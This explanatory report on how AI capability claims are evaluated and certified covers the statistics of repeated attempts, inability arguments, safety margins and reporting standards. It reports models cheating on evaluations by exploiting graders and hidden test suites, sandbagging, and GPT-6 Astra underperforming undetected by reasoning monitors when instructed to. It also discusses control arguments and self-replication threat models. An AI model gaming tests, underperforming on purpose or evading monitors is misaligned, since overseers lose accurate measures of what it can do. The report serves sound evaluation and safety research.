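Longer tasks would help with only part of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A person who reads the work is harder to satisfy than an automatic test, even when nobody cheats. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a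 whole.

Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat, so the same loophole inflates some models' scores more than others'. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on a different test by Gray Swan. The two figures for Opus 5.5 suggest that a model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test scenarios. A researcher behind CheatBench told IT Brew that adding an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

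### One success in ten tries

Suppose a system succeeds at a task 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent. It fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability of about 89%. Both 20% and 89% correctly describe the system's chance of success, the first for one attempt and the second for ten.

The 89% counts as ability if the user can recognise the right answer. An attacker trying to open a secret file on a server can see whether it opened, so with ten tries he succeeds 89% of the time, provided that his failures don't raise an alarm. As in the earlier case of one success in 1,000 outputs, the ability then belongs to the system of model, sampler and checker. But a doctor who has ten diagnoses and no way to test them is right only 20% of the time if she picks one at random. An evaluator who reports 89% for diagnosis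 has used the answer key to pick out the right one, which the doctor cannot do.

Many real checkers fall in between. Say that a checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. The probability that a submitted answer is right is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

With ten attempts, the system submits a correct answer about 69% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise that above 71%.

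The calculation also fails if 20% is an average over many tasks. A system that always solves one fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest still scores 20% after ten tries. Real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others. Treating every attempt as an independent coin toss would predict that it solves 99.9% of these tasks within ten tries, but the true figure is probably closer to two thirds.

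### What an exploit does show

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating took skill, but not the skill that the capability claim is about. To get at a hidden test suite, the model had to work out how the environment handled its submissions and write code that exploited it. Anyone worried about AI systems breaking into computers should take that seriously. But if the task was to speed up a trading program, a run that ends in an exploit is some evidence that the model can find security holes and almost no evidence that it can speed up programs.

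The human time for a task also doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. When METR counts an exploit as a success, it credits the model with the full human time for the task, perhaps eight hours, even if a person could have found the loophole in ten minutes. An evaluator who wants to measure skill at exploitation should time people at finding the same loopholes, or set hacking tasks with a separate scorer. That would distinguish a difficult attack from reading an answer file that somebody forgot to remove.

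A model may exploit a flaw in a task that it could have solved as intended, so an exploit isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability it bypassed. To find out, the evaluator has to fix the flaw and run the task again.

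## When does a failure show that a system cannot do a task?

Once an evaluator has ruled out leaked answers, shortcuts and cheating, a single success, such as opening the secret file on a practice server, shows that the model can do the task in at least one configuration, though not how reliably. A failure is weaker evidence about what the model can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can prove a dangerous ability by demonstrating it, whereas a model that fails may have an ability it did not reveal.

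A model can do a task if S(M, C) is high for at least one configuration C within the stated budget, so showing that it cannot means showing that S(M, C) is low for every configuration within that budget, including the ones nobody has tried. An *inability claim* is therefore a claim that a system cannot do a specified task even with a stated amount of elicitation.

### No successes in n attempts

Statistics can handle the part of the problem that concerns a single configuration. Suppose a model with a fixed prompt, scaffold and budget succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

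p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The approximation is poor for small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Evaluations of long tasks are often near the top of this table. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, one of them a program that tells its user when and where to stargaze. The model failed all five attempts at each. Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, and three of the five came from an earlier version of the model. The final version's two failures are compatible with a rate as high as 78%. METR used these runs only as a check on its main measurement, and they can support little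 more than that.

Even with a bound of 3%, success is likely if somebody can keep trying. At that rate, a person with 100 attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. This follows from the definition of the bound as the rate at which 100 attempts would very probably have produced a success. To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for each attempt the attacker can make, and no successes. For 100 attempts, that is roughly 5,800 failures, which could cost more than $1.7 million at the $300 per attempt that Epoch AI allowed on the Erdős problems.

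If the 100 failures come from 100 different servers, the bound applies to the average success rate across similar servers, but an attacker who can choose a target cares about the weakest one.

### Configurations nobody tried

The formula works because the failed attempts are a random sample of what the model does in one configuration. But the evaluator did not choose the configurations at random. They were chosen because they were promising, familiar or cheap, and they could not have included scaffolds published after the evaluation.

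A password-locked model could fail 10,000 times without its password. The resulting upper bound of 0.03% on its success rate would be correct for that prompt but would not limit its success rate with the password. Similarly, no model finished the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated cyberattack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a thousand failures at 10 million would not have ruled out success at 100 million.

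The closest thing to a statistic is an elicitation method's record on models whose abilities researchers already know. Redwood Research describes this as an inductive argument. If a method recovers the hidden ability in several different test models, it will probably do so in the next one. The argument has some force, but researchers planted the weaknesses in all those test models, and they can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already observed.

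### The argument a developer has to make

A developer who wants to conclude that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore needs an argument as well as a score. In industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, companies write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for cyberattacks, and Clymer and colleagues give a more general version. Both rely on an *inability argument*, which holds that the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards in place. Put together, its premises are roughly these:

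1. The test tasks are necessary steps to the harm, or easier than it.
2. The elicitation matched what the relevant actor could do.
3. The model was not sandbagging.
4. Later improvements will stay within the safety margin.

If all four premises hold and the model fails the tasks, the conclusion follows. But a developer will rarely be certain of any of them. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities. If a developer is 90% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, they should be only about 66% sure (0.9⁴) that all four hold.

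Reports of failed tests often leave such premises unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to identify and justify them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a current system but does not claim that the argument would be sound.

#### Do the tasks stand in for the harm?

Evaluators can't safely test whether a model can attack a power grid, so they use *proxy tasks*. Goemans and colleagues consider whether an AI system could help a technical person with no security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" would. Their proxies are two sets of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The argument that the system cannot provide this help fails if the untrained person, using the system, scores as well as an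 unaided apprentice. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the least demanding ways to cause harm, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

However, a task can be correlated with a dangerous ability without being necessary for it. One harm on Clymer and colleagues' list is an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet. Their example of a proxy is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. This task is much easier than causing the harm, but a system that failed at it might still earn money some other way. Failure at something the harm always requires, such as getting access to a computer to run on, would be much better evidence that the system can't cause it.

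Goemans and colleagues list more ways this premise could fail, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the system does badly. Testing abilities separately may not show what a system can do by combining them. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret. Outside review of the tasks, experiments with real people and cooperation with national security agencies would all help.

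For attacks unlike any seen before, however, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the system offline. This amounts to no longer arguing that the system can't carry out such attacks, and hoping to react in time if it does. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might come faster than the response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

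#### Could the actor have done better?

How much elicitation is enough depends on the actor's resources, which Redwood Research compares in terms of labour and skill. It imagines a red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. This team would probably be larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists put together. The terrorists could use any published scaffold or training method, but so could the red team.

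The comparison is much less favourable when the adversary is a state. Goemans and colleagues note that an intelligence agency might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software flaws. An evaluator without that collection cannot find out what the training would achieve. To allow for this, they propose counting the model as dangerous at a lower score. This is sensible, but whoever sets the threshold still has to guess how much the private data would add, because the people who know have no reason to disclose it.

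#### Did the model try?

A red team can simulate a human attacker, but it cannot show that the model did its best. Redwood Research argues that a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would face a dilemma. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, its scores on them will look odd compared with its other scores and those of earlier models. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training to make it more useful will probably remove the underperformance. The dilemma is weaker for abilities where nobody knows what score to expect, such as how well a model can manipulate its own internal states to fool a detector.

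Further training provides more direct evidence. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the "gold standard" for inability arguments, and in experiments on models made to underperform deliberately, it often restored performance with very few demonstrations. Redwood Research worries that fine-tuning could fail even when a model isn't trying to hide its ability, because the model's best strategy may not be one that people would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, agents asked for their current score about eight times as often as people did, so training a model to work like a person could make it perform worse.

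In Redwood's other example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training may never affect the sandbagging. A low score on collusion would then be weak evidence that the model cannot collude.

Evaluators also look for signs of sandbagging in models' written reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly with an automatic monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier check. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. METR thought sandbagging unlikely but called its evidence weak.

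This kind of evidence is even weaker for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. The findings mean that reasoning with no visible sign of sandbagging is no longer a good reason to believe that Astra isn't sandbagging, though they don't suggest that it does so on its own.

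### How large a margin?

A *safety margin* is the gap an evaluator keeps between a measured score and a danger threshold, to allow for ability the test missed. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that cannot find flaws but can write a working exploit when somebody points one out has a smaller margin than a model that can do neither. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

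METR (2024) recommended a margin large enough to cover later improvements by the developer before the next evaluation and by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they steal the model's parameters. One way to estimate the margin's size is to look at how much elicitation improved performance in the past, as METR did with GPT-4. METR's *Resources* calls such estimates "very approximate".

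Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of one hour on hacking tasks, and experts have set the danger threshold at 12 hours.

- The measurement could be too low by a factor of 2, which gives 2 hours.
- For five earlier models, work done after the evaluation raised the horizon by factors of 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5. Using the largest gives 2 × 2.5 = 5 hours.
- The developer is still improving the model, and horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Going from 5 hours to 12 is a factor of 2.4, which takes 4 × log₂ 2.4, or about five months.

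So the evaluator can claim inability today but has to test again within five months. If the measured horizon had been three hours, the same two factors would have raised it to 15 hours, and she could not have claimed inability, even though three hours is only a quarter of the threshold.

Five past gains are weak evidence for this. If the next gain comes from the same distribution, it has a one in six chance of being the largest yet. On the other hand, the calculation is cautious because it assumes the worst value of every factor at once. It also counts some improvement in elicitation twice, because the trend in horizons already includes it.

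#### METR's forecast for OpenAI's models

METR made a forecast of this kind when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether anything OpenAI might develop in the following six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. The model's measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible horizons and growth rates, then projected each one forward. It also moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had an equally capable model internally by then. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value.

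METR believed that most reasonable variants of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too little for either harm. Part of its reasoning was that agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. Some agents that had solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

The forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified, and METR had been making such projections for only about eight months. METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best result of any real agent on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered problematic. METR had therefore not shown that its test suite could measure a horizon of 20 hours, the figure on which its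 conclusion depended.

This became a practical problem within seven months. In June 2026, METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was below the bound it had projected for April, but the other two ways of treating the model's cheating gave a horizon far above 20 hours. The forecast may well have been right, but METR could no longer use the suite to confirm it.

#### When to test again

Such a calculation gives the latest date, and several events should bring it forward. Fine-tuning produces a different model, whose abilities nobody has tested. A new tool or a much better public scaffold can suddenly use up the margin. Goemans and colleagues want developers to attach a written procedure for revising the safety case when the threats change. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay roughly fixed, with a new evaluation for each.

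Retesting only helps if the developer can act on the result. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall parameters it has published or that somebody has stolen. The margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use it.

### When OpenAI could no longer rule it out

The margin between a model's abilities and a capability threshold runs out as models improve. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework in February 2026. Six months later it was facing the next level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

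In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. It did not claim that Astra had the ability. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

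The designation came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

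These successes prove a great deal about what Astra can do in the configurations OpenAI used. The definition requires that it can do the same in "many" critical systems, which two successes don't strictly prove, so the designation still involved some extrapolation. That extrapolation seems reasonable, since Astra had already succeeded against two very different hardened targets.

Acting before the proof was complete also makes sense when one error would be much worse than the other. A mistaken designation delays a product and slows down defenders, whose legitimate work OpenAI expects its safeguards to interrupt at times, while wrongly clearing a model could give a powerful weapon to anyone with an account. But "cannot rule out" needs a standard, because no finite number of failures rules out an ability completely. The August statement gave no score or margin that would have satisfied OpenAI,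 so outsiders could not tell how close the decision was.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The case for its safety now depended on safeguards, making it what Clymer and colleagues call a *control argument*. This has the same structure as an inability argument, except that the task the model and its users must fail at is getting past the safeguards, so the same statistics apply. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, which left other safeguards to stop the remaining 8.5%. In a separate test, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. If there were 100 such tests, that result would still be consistent with the model trying in 3% of cases.

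### Danger before release

Testing can come too late if the only deadline is the release date. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before release is probably necessary but argues that it is not sufficient. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can do harm before release. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals of its own during training or internal use.

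For example, OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. METR had recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and forecast a model's abilities before training it. Forecasts matter because somebody can steal a trained model's parameters for as long as they exist, even if the company closes its website or stops its staff from using the model.

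## What should a certified capability claim state?

Retesting a system only helps if people know exactly what the last test established. A claim such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" can't be retested because it doesn't specify the system, the tasks or a result that would refute it. The hypothetical study behind that headline shows how to fix the claim.

### Rewriting the headline

Suppose the researchers rewrite their claim until a stranger could repeat the test. They begin with the model and the date: "In November 2025, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 failed at clinical diagnosis." (The model is real, but the study and its numbers are invented.) The long name is OpenAI's identifier for one release of GPT-4o mini. The date is still useful because a company can change the filters or hidden instructions around a model without renaming it. The date also lets readers look up which better models were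 available at the time.

The claim should next state the configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor word the qualifier missing from the study's conclusion as "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search", which is short enough to fit in any abstract. A full description would add the prompt, the sampling settings and how the model was accessed, since a chat website may add instructions that an API does not.

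The researchers also have to replace "clinical diagnosis" with particular tasks and a rule for marking them. They choose 200 written cases published after the model's training ended, and count an answer as correct if it names the right diagnosis first. The marking rule can change what they conclude. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives a real example. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions that asked for one correct option each, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later asked the models to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format probably hid some of o3's progress, although OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

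#### How many cases and how many runs

The number of cases and the number of runs per case need separate mention. If the researchers run each of n cases k times, the standard error of the average score is

√((V_b + V_w / k) / n)

Here V_b is the variance in success rate between cases, and V_w is the variance in results between runs of the same case. Suppose the model scores 41%, with V_b = 0.16 and V_w = 0.082. With 200 cases and five runs of each, the 95% interval is about 41 ± 6 points. Someone who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report ± 3 points.

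Extra runs of the same cases can reduce only the part of the error that comes from V_w. One run of each case would have given ± 6.8, so the other 800 runs narrowed the margin of error by only one point. Running 400 cases once each would have given ± 4.8 with less than half as many runs. NIST's report AI 800-3 evaluates 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a more elaborate statistical model that separates these sources of variation and also estimates how hard each question is.

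#### What counts as failing

A score of 41% doesn't by itself show failure, since the cases may be hard for everyone. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the rest. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. A useful comparison also describes who the people were, how much time they had and what they could look up.

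Finally, the researchers record how hard they tried and what they left out. The finished claim reads:

> From 3 to 7 November 2025, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 listed the correct diagnosis first in 41% of attempts at 200 written cases published after its training (five runs per case, 95% interval 35% to 47%). It ran through OpenAI's API at default settings, with one fixed prompt and no worked examples, tools or web search. Two doctors marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Thirty family doctors, with ten minutes per case and no reference works, averaged 63%. The researchers wrote the prompt in an afternoon and did not try other prompts, larger models, web search, repeated sampling or fine-tuning.

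This is too long for a headline, but a short version can still be accurate: "A small 2024 model without tools diagnosed fewer written cases correctly than family doctors did."

### What published studies leave out

Very few papers contain all of this. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 4,766 full texts for details of the test. They also cite a study by Ko and colleagues, who checked 159 papers published in leading journals about medical uses of language models.

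| Detail | Full texts in the audit | Leading medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | – | 96.9% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% | 50.9% |
| Prompt | 71.9% (general strategy) | 49.1% (exact wording) |
| Reasoning on or off | 21.2% | – |
| Tools | 5.6% | 6.3% (web access only) |
| Handling of random variation | – | 15.1% |

The audit's figures for reasoning and tools cover only papers about models that have the relevant feature. The share that state whether reasoning was on falls to 2.2% (23 of 1,044) in abstracts.

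Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. None of the 705 papers on education or the 84 on law did. The overall share of papers with full disclosure rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but there is no sign that researchers have become more likely to report when they ran their tests.

These rates are approximate. A language model extracted the details, and Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of only about a quarter of their papers, with medicine and education over-represented. Many researchers who didn't mention tools probably used none, but a reader can't distinguish their studies from ones in which the model had a search engine.

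### Three reporting standards

Several groups have written lists of what evaluators should disclose. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for published tests of named language models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for developers' reports on a new model's safety tests. NIST, the US standards agency, announced its own draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

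| | VERSIO-AI v1.2 | STREAM v1 | NIST AI 800-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Gringras and Salahshoor | Eight researchers, including staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, who consulted 23 experts | NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| What it covers | Tests of language models on applied tasks | Benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities | Automated benchmark tests of language models |
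| Length | 13 items | 28 criteria | – |
| Status | Proposal (2026), with a 60-day comment period | First version (August 2025), voluntary | Public draft for voluntary use, with comments due by 31 March 2026 |
| Elicitation | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffold, prompting, sampling | Active safeguards, prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold; for full credit also token limits, prompt design and any fine-tuning data | NAAIMES lists it among texts that treat scaffold design and test environments for agents in more depth |
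| Measured compliance | No overall rate; its developers name six papers as good examples | Three developers' reports, all older than the standard | None known |

VERSIO-AI and STREAM each omit something the diagnosis claim needs. STREAM has no separate criterion for the test date, which is an item in VERSIO-AI. STREAM requires an uncertainty interval, the results of any tests under other conditions (or a statement that there were none), and a description of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. None of these has its own item in VERSIO-AI. Researchers from Princeton University sent findings to NIST on the reliability of agents, which an average score can hide.

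Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three VERSIO-AI items: the exact model version, the reasoning mode (where the model has one), and a description of the claim's scope that fits the model. A paper on GPT-5.4 mini that claimed to describe the frontier of AI would fail. They estimate that stating all three items takes about two sentences. Their separate specification instead requires the version and the date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Any minimum should include the date, because readers need it to place a result among the models of its time and fewer than one paper in five states it.

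#### How three developers did on STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were unusually detailed. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test across all the reports partly met the criterion, so each company could improve a lot by copying the others. But none of the reports met the criterion on elicitation detail, gave a sample question, or specified what results would have led to a different conclusion about risk.

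The assessment is limited because all three assessors had helped write STREAM, and because the companies could not have followed a standard that did not exist yet. The assessors sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment, which makes gross errors less likely. The result describes what developers thought worth reporting in early 2025, and later reports may well be better.

### Three kinds of certificate

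A certificate is a written statement in which a responsible body vouches for a capability claim. The evidence needed depends on whether the claim is that a system can do a task, that it cannot, or that somebody tested it properly.

An *ability certificate* confirms that a system can do a task, so evidence from one configuration that works is enough. That evidence should include successes on fresh tasks, checks for leaked answers, shortcuts and human help, and enough runs to show reliability. The certifying body should certify the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate. If a system solves 190 of 200 tasks, it scores 95%, but the certificate should state about 91%, where the 95% confidence interval starts.

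An *inability certificate* confirms an inability claim, so it needs evidence for every premise of the inability argument, from the choice of tasks to the safety margin.

An easy test can also support an inability certificate, but an ability certificate needs tasks at least as hard as the real work. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert-level skill, because helping with real laboratory work is much harder than choosing among answers. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill.

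A *conduct certificate* confirms that the evaluators carried out a test properly. The certifying body would want a preregistered plan, complete logs, and proof that the evaluators tested the version the developer released. It should also check that nobody used the held-out tasks during development and, ideally, repeat part of the test.

This last kind, the conduct certificate, is the easiest to misread. A flawlessly run test deserves one even if the test is irrelevant, and a sound test deserves one even if it found a dangerous ability. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using their standard to judge whether a model is safe, because it covers only the quality of reporting. If a product page advertises that outsiders "independently evaluated" a model for biological risk, many readers will conclude that the model cannot help make a weapon.

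### When a certificate should lapse

A conduct certificate describes a past event, so it does not need an expiry date, but the issuer should withdraw it if the test items turn out to have leaked. The other two can become false.

| Change | Ability certificate | Inability certificate |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Lapses, because the update may have weakened the ability | Lapses |
| New scaffold or tool | Lapses for the changed system | Lapses unless the claim excludes such aids |
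| Larger budget | Usually stands | Lapses |
| Set date | Useful if the tasks themselves change over time | Necessary |

An inability certificate needs a date because other people's work, such as a better scaffold, can undermine it without anyone informing the certifying body. Lower token prices can also undermine it. If the certificate covers an attacker with $2,000 and the price of tokens halves, the same money buys twice as many attempts, even though the system hasn't changed. The certificate should therefore state the budget in tokens as well as in money.

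Under one of STREAM's criteria, developers should predict how much better elicitation might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish its parameters. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, users raise performance on most tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months of release. None of the criteria sets an expiry date, but a certifying body could derive one from such a forecast by working out when the safety margin would run out. For the model with a one-hour time horizon on hacking tasks and a danger threshold of 12 hours, that margin was about five months.

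#### A claim that is true of the model and false of the system

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that is built on a model M and has no tools. In March, evaluators ask it 200 questions about drug recalls that regulators announced after M's training ended. It answers none correctly, which puts its success rate on such questions below about 1.5% in that configuration. A certificate then states that "the assistant cannot identify recent drug recalls", and the hospital tells its pharmacists to look up recent recalls elsewhere.

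In June, the supplier connects the assistant to a database of recalls. The evaluators repeat the test, and the assistant answers 188 of the 200 questions correctly. In the notation used earlier, S(M, C₁) = 0 and S(M, C₂) = 94%. M still cannot identify these recalls without tools, but the certificate is about the assistant, so its claim became false when the supplier connected the database.

A check of the model's version would have missed this, because the identifier was the same in March and June. The certificate needed to name the whole system and to expire when any of its tools changed. If it had stated that "M, without tools, cannot identify recalls announced after its training", that claim would still be correct, but it would no longer describe the product in use. The hospital would then need a new test before relying on the assistant, since an assistant that identifies 94% of recalls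 still misses about one in 17.

### Leaked questions, hazardous detail and box-ticking

Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, because they end up in training data. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example is much less risky than publishing the whole benchmark and tells readers a lot. The report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but prints none of them, so readers cannot tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or for planning. Evaluators can also keep the test data private, and NIST has launched its planned programme of such tests, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

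Because some details could help an attacker, STREAM lets developers redact the dangerous parts of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen. They may also leave a detail out of the public report without losing credit if they give it to an independent party, such as a government institute, that confirms the relevant facts in writing.

This works well for a question about a pathogen but less well for elicitation. To judge the evaluators' effort, readers need to see the prompts and fine-tuning that raised a dangerous score, but these are also what an attacker would most want, and they may be commercially valuable. If they are hidden, readers have to trust the independent party's judgement of whether the effort was good enough.

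Another objection is that checklists reward form over substance. The medical journal papers that Ko and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since nearly all gave the model's version but hardly any mentioned web access. A researcher can also satisfy the item on prompting by fully describing a bad prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their audit recorded only whether a paper described its prompting strategy, not whether the strategy was good.

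McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty compliance by asking specific questions. For instance, a developer has to state whether an independent group checked the answer key. It is harder to meet that requirement with a vague sentence than it would be to meet a request to describe how the test was made. They also accept that a badly flawed evaluation can meet their standard if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws.

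Their own model answer for the elicitation criterion illustrates this. It describes an imaginary evaluation in which the evaluators generate five responses to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. A user may be unable to pick out that response, like the doctor with ten diagnoses and no way to test them. A report with this passage could still earn full credit, but a careful reader would know to discount the score, which they couldn't do if the report gave only a percentage.

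## Who can certify a capability claim, and what do the rules require?

A developer can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist while still evaluating its own system. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected to a standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Older industries avoid this by dividing the work among separate bodies.

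### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

In *testing*, a laboratory might drop a bicycle helmet onto an anvil and measure how much of the impact reaches the dummy head inside. *Auditing* compares what an organisation does with what it should do, so an auditor might check the factory's records to see whether later helmets match the one the laboratory tested. In *certification*, a body independent of the manufacturer compares the evidence with a published standard and states in writing that the helmet meets it. In *accreditation*, another body, usually a national one, examines whether the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial.

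Of testing, auditing and certification, only testing is well established for AI capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models under voluntary agreements with developers, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. Nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio also test models. Outside audits of how developers control their own AI agents began in 2026. Certification of what a model can do exists only as a proposal. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes plans for "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specific claims or requirements. A company can already get an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not what its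 models can do.

A certifier of AI capabilities would also lack a standard like the helmet certifier's, which specifies how much force is too much. The reporting standards for AI tests call for disclosure but set no pass mark. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found no agreed terminology or set of methods for evaluating large general-purpose models, and described their evaluation as voluntary and at the companies' discretion.

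### What each level of access can support

Developers control most of the access a certifier would need. Outsiders can do some evaluations without a developer's help, as NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) notes, but others require the developer to grant access.

| Access | What evaluators can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the product can do a task | Whether refusals hide an ability |
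| Version without refusals | What a user could do after getting round the safeguards | Whether the model underperforms on purpose |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a success came from cheating, or a failure from a fixable mistake | Reasoning that the model leaves out or disguises |
| Parameters, or a fine-tuning service | What an attacker could do after further training | Whether better data or more training would achieve more |
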